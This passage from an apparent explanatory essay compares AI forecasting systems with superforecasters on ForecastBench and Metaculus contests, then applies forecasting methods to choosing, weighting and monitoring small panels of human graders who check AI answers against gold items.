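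Better models and better software around them seem to have helped AI forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot that ran OpenAI's o3 model with a simple standard prompt came second out of 96. In early 2026, the best bot with such a prompt came 18th out of 173, behind systems that did more elaborate research.

The comparison also depends on which AI forecasters the Pros face. In February 2026, Metaculus expected AI to overtake the Pros by mid-2027, but based this date on individual models with a standard prompt. A team of the ten best specialised bots was already close to the Pros in the contest then under way.

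### One against one, and one against a panel

ForecastBench compares each AI system with the median of several superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* argued that this is unfair because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any particular member. The reader suggested comparing one model with one person, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

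The hypothetical elite forecasters from earlier have a shared error of 0.010 and an individual error of 0.020. The formula for shared and individual error gives a total error of 0.030 for one of them and 0.0125 for the average of eight. An AI system with an error of 0.020 would be more accurate on average than each of the eight, but less accurate than their combined forecast.

The early 2026 contest allows all three comparisons on roughly the same questions.

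| Comparison | AI side's score |
|---|---|
| Best-ranked bot against the average individual Pro | about −2 |
| Best-ranked bot against the Pro team | −4.5 |
| Team of ten bots against the Pro team | −1.25 |

(The first figure is the difference between average scores on a leaderboard of individual bots and Pros, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two.) The bot's deficit was more than twice as large against the Pros' combined forecast as against a typical Pro. Putting the bot on a team with nine others removed most of that larger deficit.

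The humans appeared stronger in the individual rankings than in the team result. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in early 2026, and Wilson reports that four of the ten did so in the summer.

In early 2026, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, but larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while the top ten scored −0.26. If the Pros had been compared only with the full team, they would have appeared far ahead in a season when the best bots were about level with them. As in ACE, a small group chosen by track record beat a much larger crowd that included many weak forecasters.

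Combining bots may also remove less error than combining people, because many bots rely on the same models and probably share many of those models' errors. In a Metaculus survey of bot makers after the early 2026 contest, the ten best-placed respondents outside Metaculus all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts.

A single AI entry on a leaderboard can be a panel of models. The leading system on ForecastBench, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several models and uses another model to analyse their reasoning. Comparing this system with one superforecaster would favour the AI, much as comparing one simple model with a panel's median favours the humans.

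The right comparison depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know whether AI has better judgement than a skilled person needs to compare it with individual forecasters. A company considering replacing a panel with an AI service should compare the service with the panel's combined forecast, and should also consider cost. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At those prices, many buyers would accept a slightly less accurate forecast.

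### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. The evidence for parity is weaker for two xAI entries, with p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and for one Google DeepMind entry, with a p-value of 0.14.

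Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time an AI had done so. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. A preliminary leaderboard showed 17 entries above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

The institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so the newer AI systems answered different questions. To compare the two groups, ForecastBench adjusts each score for question difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market.

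*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, gives an example of the calculation. On the 57 market questions resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220. Its lead of 0.0047 is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% range for the superforecasters alone runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016.

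Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with superforecasters from a single round in July 2024. It adds that these superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", whereas discussion and updating are essential to Good Judgment's method. Here too, the company has a commercial interest in the result.

The age of the forecasts matters mainly because the institute has to compare scores on different questions. Superforecasters' judgement is unlikely to have changed much in two years, but their tools have changed. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. A new human panel might therefore do better than the 2024 one partly because of AI.

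The claim that the panelists worked largely alone omits the group stage in the second half of the 2024 round. Both the panelists and the AI systems had to submit by a fixed date and could not update their forecasts for months. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable test of one-time forecasts, but it provides little evidence about how either group would perform on long-running questions that allow updates. ACE's superforecasters gained a lot from updating frequently on such questions.

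Good Judgment also considers the panel too small. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* says that even the company's most basic client projects normally use at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the average in the 2024 round. With the invented elite numbers above, going from 8 to 16 people would lower the error by only about 0.001. More time or better discussion could help more if it reduced the error that panel members share.

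The type of question may matter more than the size of the panel. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, and AI developers have had two years to study where its dataset questions come from. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the institute had earlier found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts consulted for the post still thought top superforecasters were better at these.

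The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would allow a comparison on current questions. There seem to be no published results from it yet.

### Forecasting with the market price in hand

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before their answers are due. Some models rely heavily on it. Good Judgment quotes the institute's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. The model submitted that exact price as its forecast on 26 of 122 questions.

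Dominus measured how much this information helps. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. The table gives their typical scores on the Brier Index, the benchmark's published scale, where higher is better. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), and the last column gives the equivalent difficulty-adjusted Brier scores.

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
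|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| A copy of the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The baseline models did little better than a forecaster who always says 50% when they weren't given the market price. Adding the price improved them greatly, but they were still less accurate than the price itself. Of the 527 entries with enough data to test, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

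The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so the AI systems had no special advantage. But because both groups started from a crowd's combined forecast, scores on these questions mainly measure how well a forecaster can improve on a crowd, not how well a small panel or an AI system would do on a question that no market covers.

Researchers also need to be careful when comparing these scores over time. The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions had become harder. Their forecasts dated from 2024, and their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173 throughout.

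Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions as evidence that superforecasters can still spot market errors. The AI system in that test only matched the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based sources. In September 2025, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s (percent). The superforecasters were right, but on the 0–1 Brier scale, a correct forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.006.

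### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal tournament open to humans and bots. The Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, while humans came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the winning bot in less than 150 hours. In the spring cup, humans came first and second, and Preseen's AI came third.

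These placings are weaker evidence than the contests between Pros and bots, partly because of luck. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says each cup has about fifty questions. In the early 2026 contest, an individual's average score over 99 questions typically had a 95% range of about ±7 points, which would widen to about ±10 with fifty questions. The first- and ninth-ranked Pros in that contest were less than 5 points apart, so the order at the top of a cup could easily change with a different set of questions.

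The number of entrants on each side also affects who wins. If 20 bots and 10 humans entered a tournament, all equally skilled and with independent luck, a bot would win two times out of three. In the contests with Pros, Metaculus chose both teams before comparing them, so neither side could benefit from having more entrants.

The cup's scoring rewards the forecasters who are closest to the truth for longest, which suits bots that can monitor the news around the clock. The human entrants chose to take part and are not necessarily the world's best, so a win over them is weaker evidence about how bots compare with elite forecasters than a close result against ten Pros. Telling the Future calls the placings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. Still, AI systems finished near the top in two successive cups, which would be unlikely if they were much worse than the best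 human entrants.

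## Building a panel to grade AI answers that can be checked

AI systems also answer questions that already have a right answer, such as whether a proof is valid or a quotation is genuine. Checking these answers doesn't require waiting for an event, but it can still be slow or expensive. A specialist may need hours to go through a proof, and an organisation with 10,000 answers may be able to check only 300 fully. It can ask a panel of people to judge whether each of the other 9,700 is right, and use the panel's verdict in place of a full check.

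Evaluation is already a growing bottleneck in translation, according to *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), because better AI translations contain subtler errors that trained people need time to find.

The 300 fully checked answers can serve as gold items, which are test items with known answers. An organiser can use them to measure a grader's accuracy, much as a tournament measures a forecaster's accuracy on questions with known outcomes.

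### A procedure borrowed from forecasting

The following procedure is an inference from the Good Judgment Project's forecasting methods, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole on graders.

1. Give all candidates the same gold items.
2. Correct their scores for luck.
3. Choose a small panel from the top, with perhaps three to five people for each answer.
4. Have graders record their verdicts before they see or discuss anyone else's.
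5. Combine the verdicts, giving more weight to more accurate graders.
6. Keep mixing unmarked gold items into the ordinary work, to find out whether anyone's accuracy has declined.

### Testing the candidates

As with forecasters, the candidates with the best scores will regress to the mean. Suppose candidates' true accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. On a test of 50 items, luck adds a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 50), which is also about 6 points. The share of a candidate's lead that the organiser should expect to last is

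variance of true accuracy / (variance of true accuracy + variance from luck),

or about half. A candidate who scores 90% is therefore probably right only about 82% of the time. On a test of 200 items, luck adds only 3 points, about 80% of the lead should last, and the estimate rises to 87%. The organiser won't know the spread of true accuracy in advance, but can estimate its variance by subtracting the variance from luck from the variance of the scores.

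Some recent projects have tested graders before hiring them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes a qualification task in which 230 crowd workers marked errors in AI-written texts. The researchers selected 50 for the main task. Candidates had to score above 0.5 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real errors they found with the share of their marks that were correct. Everyone received about £9.58 an hour for the test, whether or not they passed.

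*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a pilot in which four professional annotation teams competed to grade research reports and five competed to grade coding work. The researchers hired the most accurate team in each field, and both were right on more than 90% of their pilot items. Those scores probably overstate the teams' accuracy slightly, because each team was chosen for having the highest score.

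*D2VBench* (2026) set its bar with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Candidates labelled 50 samples and needed a kappa above 0.75 with the gold labels. If there were two possible verdicts and both were equally common, that would mean agreeing on more than 87.5% of the samples. The labels concerned values, so the test measured agreement with experts rather than factual accuracy.

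Other projects rely on credentials. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) chose raters for their expertise and experience, and they included tenured scholars and journalists who had covered one subject for decades. An advanced degree was unrelated to accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, but credentials may matter more in grading, where an untrained person may not understand the answer. An organiser could use credentials to decide who takes the test, then select raters by their scores on the gold items.

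Small panels of graders are already normal, but few are carefully selected. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated long AI-written texts. Among the papers that reported the number of graders, the median was three. Only 22% of the papers described any procedure for ensuring quality, and 6% filtered out poor data. None calculated in advance how many texts it needed to detect a difference between systems.

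In interviews for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), practitioners said their biggest decision in managing annotators was whom to use, and many could not afford to use experts regularly.

### Three skilled graders or twenty-one ordinary ones

If graders make errors independently, an organiser can calculate how accurate their majority will be. Suppose three graders are each right 90% of the time. Their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

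0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%.

For any odd number n of graders who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k graders out of n. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785. If p is above 50%, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

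A majority vote of fifteen graders who are each right 70% of the time is right 95.0% of the time, and with twenty-one graders this rises to 97.4%. On these assumptions, twenty-one ordinary graders are slightly more accurate than three skilled ones, and they are cheaper if a skilled grader costs more than seven times as much as an ordinary one.

The comparison changes if some answers mislead everyone. A fluent proof may contain an error in a step that most readers skip, or an answer may repeat a common misconception. If one item in ten misleads every ordinary grader, and each grader is still right 70% of the time overall, then each must be right on 77.8% of the remaining items.

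| Panel | All errors independent | One item in ten misleads every ordinary grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary grader | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 15 ordinary graders | 95.0% | 89.2% |
| 21 ordinary graders | 97.4% | 89.8% |
| Unlimited ordinary graders | 100% | 90.0% |
| 3 skilled graders | 97.2% | 97.2% |

A majority vote of the ordinary graders cannot be right more than 90% of the time, however many the organiser hires. Shared error limits a crowd of forecasters in the same way.

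The skilled panel reaches 97.2% accuracy only if its members' errors are independent. If one item in fifty misled all three, and each was still right 90% of the time overall, their majority would be right 96.1% of the time. The organiser should therefore include some gold items that most people get wrong. A test of easy items would mainly measure how careful people are, and might select people who are misled by the same items as everyone else.

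### Weighting the votes

A simple majority wastes information when some graders are better than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that the best weight for a grader who is right with probability p is

ln(p / (1 − p)).

The result assumes that graders err independently and that the two possible verdicts are equally likely beforehand. A grader who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses gets 0. One 90% grader therefore outweighs two 70% graders, whose weights add up to 1.69. If the 90% grader calls an answer right and the other two call it wrong, the answer has a 62% chance of being right. A third 70% grader who also called it wrong would bring their total to 2.54 and reverse the verdict.

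Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. The best member alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and a weighted majority 92.7%. Under the weighted majority, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. A simple majority does worse than the best member because the three weaker people can outvote the two stronger ones.

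Each person's weight depends only on their own accuracy, so an organiser can add or remove graders without recalculating everyone else's.

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tried a fuller version of this method on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers judged whether one sentence followed from another in one task, and which of two events happened first in a second. The researchers learned each worker's habits from gold items and tested the weighted vote on other items. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority, by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the first task and 3.4 on the second. This supports weighting people by their gold-item record, though the researchers did not use those records to pick a smaller panel.

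Their version gives a grader's two verdicts different weights. Suppose a grader passes 95% of right answers but catches only 60% of wrong ones. When she calls an answer wrong, her vote has a weight of ln(0.60 / 0.05), or 2.48. When she calls it right, the weight is only ln(0.95 / 0.40), or 0.87, because she also passes 40% of wrong answers.

It also accounts for how often the AI's answers are right to begin with. If an AI system is right 80% of the time, each answer starts with a weight of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, in its favour. If only one grader, who is right 70% of the time, judges an answer and calls it wrong, the answer still has a 63% chance of being right.

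A grader with a perfect test score would get an infinite weight. Snow and colleagues avoided this by adding one imaginary item to each count. In the simpler formula, a score of 20 out of 20 then becomes 21 out of 22, which gives a weight of 3.04.

Adding up these weights also extremizes the panel's confidence. When three independent graders who are each right 90% of the time agree, the odds that their verdict is correct are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. This is a probability of about 99.9%, the same as extremizing 90% with a = 3. An organiser might use this confidence to decide which answers need a full check.

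That confidence can be badly wrong when graders share errors. In the example with misleading items, all twenty-one ordinary graders would give the same wrong verdict on every misleading item, and they would all be right on only about 0.5% of the other items. About 96% of their unanimous verdicts would therefore be wrong, while the formula would give odds of about 50 million to one that each was right. Real misleading items seldom fool every grader, but an organiser should still check some unanimous verdicts in full.

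Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people whose judgements are related as a bloc. For example, if three graders all look things up with the same AI tool, the organiser could combine their verdicts into one and weight it according to how often it is right on gold items. That weight would reflect any errors the three share.

### Detecting a decline

A grader's record can go out of date when the AI systems change. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 articles. The researchers knew which were which, so every article was in effect a gold item.

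One of their five skilled graders caught 87% to 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches. When the researchers switched to a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, the grader caught only 17%, and when they told o1-pro to make its writing seem more human in the last batch, the grader caught none. The grader's overall accuracy, which includes the human articles, fell from 97% in the third batch to 58% and then 48%. By the formula above, the grader's correct weight fell from 3.37 to 0.34 and then to roughly zero.

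The panel's majority vote was barely less accurate, because the other four graders remained accurate. It identified 29 of the 30 AI articles in the fourth batch and all 30 in the fifth. But gold items drawn only from older models would not have revealed the problem, so the organiser needs new gold items from every new system the panel grades.

Twenty gold items are enough to detect a large drop in a grader's accuracy. If the organiser reviews anyone who makes six or more errors on them, a grader who is still right 90% of the time has about a 1% chance of a needless review, while one whose accuracy has fallen to 60% has an 87% chance of being caught. If one item in ten is gold, the check takes 200 items of work, and smaller drops take longer to detect.

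*Play Favorites* (2025) describes an in-house team that used a similar panel, in which three trained raters assessed each AI response. A more experienced group had labelled 210 of the same responses, and the raters matched those labels 91% of the time on average. The team removed raters who repeatedly failed attention checks and had other raters redo their work.

### Studies of skilled and ordinary graders

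No published study seems to have compared a small panel, chosen for its members' records on gold items, with a larger, unselected crowd on the same answers. The closest studies compare groups that differ in training, background or experience.

Snow and colleagues provide the classic case for using ordinary graders. They collected ten labels per item on five language tasks, 21,690 labels in all, for $25.82. In one task, workers rated the emotions in news headlines, and the study measured how well their ratings correlated with those of experts. On average, it took four workers to match one expert. The number ranged from two for anger and sadness to nine for surprise, and even ten workers could not match one expert on fear. The study compared groups of workers with a single expert, so it does not show how they would have done against a panel of three.

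Russell and colleagues found a much larger gap. Their four non-experts seldom or never used AI for writing. On the first 60 articles, they flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than chance. They still rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, close to the experts' 4.39, so a grader's confidence is a poor substitute for a gold-item test.

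The majority of the five experts was wrong on only 1 of the 300 articles. If the non-experts' true accuracy was 52.5%, matching that record by majority vote would take roughly 3,000 of them, all erring independently. At the study's rate of $2 per person per article, they would cost about $6,000 per article, compared with $10 for the five experts. But with only 240 non-expert judgements, their true accuracy could easily be 50%, in which case adding more non-experts would not help.

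The researchers found these experts partly through a test with known answers. One person in their first group of five did almost perfectly, so they recruited four more people with similar experience, all of whom did well on the same articles. Selecting people by background worked here, but the study had no large crowd for comparison.

In translation, ordinary graders did better than that. Popov and colleagues compared 35 professional translators who had passed a selection test with 82 assessors who knew both languages well but had no translation training. Both groups marked errors in English-to-Russian translations, and the researchers used the marks to decide which of two translations was better. The translators agreed with one another on 75.3% of pairs. The assessors agreed with the translators on 68.0% when they saw both translations together and 65.0% when they saw one at a time. Translators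 spent about 14 minutes on each segment, and assessors about 5.

These figures also allow a rough cost comparison. Suppose one translation in each pair is truly better and everyone errs independently. Two experts with accuracy a then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²,

so 75.3% agreement implies that each expert is right about 86% of the time. By the same reasoning, the assessors' 68.0% implies an accuracy of about 75%. A majority of three assessors would reach 85%, nearly matching one expert for about the same total time. Five would reach 90%. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), expert translators earned double the hourly wage of other annotators. At that rate, five assessors would cost slightly less than one expert.

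This calculation favours the larger group, but it assumes that the assessors make mistakes independently. The comparison did not pool their verdicts, so it cannot show whether they missed the same errors. The annual WMT translation contests once relied on crowd workers for much of their grading but later moved towards professional translators. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) attributes the change to professionals' ability to tell human translations from machine ones.

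AI graders may cost even less. On the same test of choosing between translations, an evaluator that combined three AI models agreed with the experts on 69.3% of pairs. Popov and colleagues estimate that their AI evaluators cost about a twentieth as much as expert annotation.

Two studies of text labelling also favour trained people, though many of the labels can't be checked against a correct answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers did labelling tasks from 14 earlier papers. They consistently agreed less with the original human coders than other coders or AI models did. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had three experts and a group of crowd workers judge 200 supportive conversations. Median agreement (kappa) was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the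 crowd and the median expert.

### More graders or more answers

The best number of graders also depends on what the organiser wants to know. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises that objective labels need only one careful grader, or several to catch lapses of attention. One grader may be too few when every verdict matters, since a grader who is right 90% of the time gets one answer in ten wrong. But if the aim is to measure how often an AI system is right, one grader per answer can be the best use of the money.

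Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and the budget pays for 600 verdicts from 90% graders. With one grader per answer, the panel will pass 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the answers. The organiser knows the graders' accuracy from gold items, so she can correct this figure:

true share right = (share passed + p − 1) / (2p − 1) = (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 80%.

The standard error of this estimate is 2.2 points. If she instead assigns three graders to each of 200 answers, the verdict on each answer is more accurate, but the standard error rises to 3.1 points because she has sampled fewer answers. The correction assumes that graders are equally accurate on right and wrong answers.

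Two studies favored rating more items over collecting many ratings of each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating every document once gave more stable rankings of translation systems than rating half as many documents twice. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowd workers to test explanations of what individual units in an AI model respond to. At $0.004 a rating, one or two raters per item gave the lowest expected error for most budgets, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. They chose two raters for each of 90 items, which cost about $0.72 per explanation.

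Research on subjective questions instead supports using many raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that spending a fixed budget on as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons between AI models more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that modelling each rater's habits raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 for judgements of toxic language, and from 40 to 100 for another set of ratings. People can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic, so researchers need many raters to measure the range of opinion. When an answer is either right or wrong, extra graders help only by correcting errors.

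## Where the comparison between forecasting and grading fails

The case for a small panel of graders rests on an analogy. A small group with the best records beat a much larger crowd at forecasting, so a small panel with the best gold-item records should beat a larger crowd at grading. This follows only if five things are true of graders:

1. Skill at grading is stable, and a test of reasonable length can measure it.
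2. People who grade one set of answers well also grade new ones well.
3. Choosing people by their records lowers the error they share.
4. The answer keys that the organiser scores them against are right.
5. The gain in accuracy is worth the cost of finding the people.

ACE gave some support to the first three premises for forecasters, and the answer to a question such as who became president of Russia in 2012 is not in dispute. Grading differs enough from forecasting that each premise needs separate evidence for graders.

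### Telling a good grader from a slightly worse one

Suppose that one grader is right 90% of the time and another 85%, and that each judges n gold items. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

√((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / n) = √(0.2175 / n).

The 5-point gap equals two standard errors when

n = 0.2175 × (2 / 0.05)² = 348.

An organiser therefore needs about 350 gold items per grader, more than the 300 fully checked answers in the earlier example. With 100 items, the weaker grader would match or beat the stronger one in about one in six tests.

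A season of ACE had only 85 to 147 questions, few enough for luck to affect the rankings. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers events with a true probability of 50%. A forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating one who always says 50% over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, and thinks he probably got lucky.

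Skill also looks less stable in some tournaments than in others. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that among 326 volunteers in a later IARPA tournament, accuracy on one set of 94 questions correlated only 0.36 with accuracy on another set. The correlation was 0.54 among 547 Mechanical Turk workers.

Ranking hundreds of candidates is harder than comparing two, because some candidates will reach the top of a long list by luck. Suppose 300 candidates take a test of 100 gold items, and 30 of them are right 90% of the time while the other 270 are right 85% of the time. About ten of the stronger candidates will score 92 or more, but so will about seven of the weaker ones, because there are so many of them. With 350 items and a cutoff of 90%, about 16 of the stronger candidates and one of the weaker ones would pass.

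The most accurate forecasters can be unlikely to win a forecasting tournament. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 forecasters answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while some of the many less accurate forecasters happened to err towards what occurred. The effect weakened when even the best forecasters made sizeable errors. Grading should not show the extreme form of this effect, because a wrong verdict never earns credit if the answer key is right, whereas an overconfident forecast often does.

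An organiser can also use fewer items if all candidates judge the same ones, because differences in difficulty then partly cancel out. If two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the number needed falls from 350 to about 245. Harder items may help more. If the 90% grader scores 80% on them and the 85% grader scores 65%, about 70 are enough. A grader can also finish in days a test that would take a forecaster years.

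Large differences in accuracy are easy to detect. On a 30-item test, the gap between a 90% grader and a 70% one is two standard errors. Gold items can therefore screen out weak graders, but a short test's ranking of the best graders mostly reflects luck.

### Carrying a record to new answers

A gold-item score is useful only if it predicts how accurately a grader will judge other answers. Tetlock reported two correlations between experts' forecasting performance inside and outside their specialty, the higher of which was 0.39. If grading performance in two fields correlated at that level, a candidate who scored two standard deviations above average in one field would be expected to score only 0.78 standard deviations above average in the other.

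Superforecasters' skill extends to some tasks other than forecasting. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, compared them with ordinary forecasters and undergraduates in two surveys. Participants put numbers on phrases such as "likely", chose which evidence to look at and solved probability problems. In one problem, 1% of women screened have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

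(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%.

Superforecasters tied with or beat both other groups. Part of their advantage may have come from experience in elite teams, since the ordinary forecasters had worked alone and had no training in probability. More importantly for grading, the problem contains every fact needed to solve it, whereas someone checking a proof or a diagnosis has to know things that are not on the page.

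Research on doctors finds much less transfer. *Clinical Reasoning*, an article on medical education, reports that success on a problem in one discipline is a poor predictor of success in another, and that performance varies even between cases with the same diagnosis. *Virtual patients in the acquisition of clinical reasoning skills* likewise calls the lack of significant transfer between clinical domains a crucial finding of the field.

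This is probably because diagnosis depends more on knowledge than on method. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes early studies in which medical students and experts reasoned in the same way, forming a few hypotheses early and then testing them, but the experts had better hypotheses. These findings concern diagnosis, but grading an AI's medical answers requires much the same knowledge.

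Mathematics is at least as specialised. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a benchmark for testing AI systems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. An excellent record on number theory would not qualify someone to check work in algebraic geometry. Forecasting world events relies more on news that anyone can read, which may be why forecasters and health professionals performed similarly in the best comparison Leech and Yagudin found.

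The best reply is to draw the gold items from the same field as the work. Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, tested this on Mechanical Turk with an easy and a hard task from one domain. Workers who were given the hard qualification test were more accurate on both tasks. On the hard task, workers with Amazon's general "Masters" label were less accurate than those who had passed a qualification test. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that accuracy on gold items transfers within a field but not between fields, so an organiser who grades answers in several fields would need a separate set of gold items for each.

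### What the graders all read

In ACE, superforecasters seem to have shared less error than the ordinary crowd. Nobody seems to have measured whether choosing graders by their records has the same effect. Grading also has a source of shared error that forecasting mostly lacks. Every panel member reads the same AI answer, usually with the AI's argument for it, and that argument may be a fluent defence of a wrong answer.

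In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such arguments affect people's verdicts. They took problems from an entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges and recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but could seldom solve these problems. Each person judged eight answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct verdict. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five versions of the experiment.

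| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and the AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations create "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3% compared with 40.9% to 43.9% for the others. The table fits a milder conclusion, that one-sided explanations make people more likely to accept right answers and perhaps wrong ones too. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 verdicts, so even the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is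 only about one standard error.

If the 58% is roughly right, a large panel can be wrong more often than a single grader. Suppose a case for a wrong answer persuades each grader with 58% probability, independently of the others. A majority of 101 graders would then accept the answer about 95% of the time, because when each grader is more likely to be wrong than right, adding graders makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

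Gold items can show the organiser how much of the panel should have to accept an answer for it to pass. If individual graders accept 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, the organiser can require two thirds of the panel to accept an answer instead of half. About 95% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones would then pass. This assumes that all wrong answers are equally persuasive. In practice some will persuade almost everyone, and no voting rule can catch those.

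Two other experiments suggest that an AI's verdict can do harm even without a persuasive argument. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw an AI's prediction and then an explanation of it. When the prediction was wrong, they were right 33.67% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04% after the explanation. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reported illegal online content with an AI's help. Their choice of legal provision became much less accurate when the AI was wrong. The damage was smaller with an "evaluative" format, which weighs the evidence for and against the options, than with a conventional explanation.

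An organiser can control what graders see, and when. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from OpenAI, describes a review in which five software engineers judged each coding task from the task itself, its tests and a reference solution before they looked at an AI's analysis. Graders must read a proof to judge it, but they can try a short-answer problem themselves before seeing the answer, though this takes more time. The claim that selection lowers shared error is a plausible guess until someone compares the errors of selected and unselected graders on the same answers.

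### When the answer key is wrong

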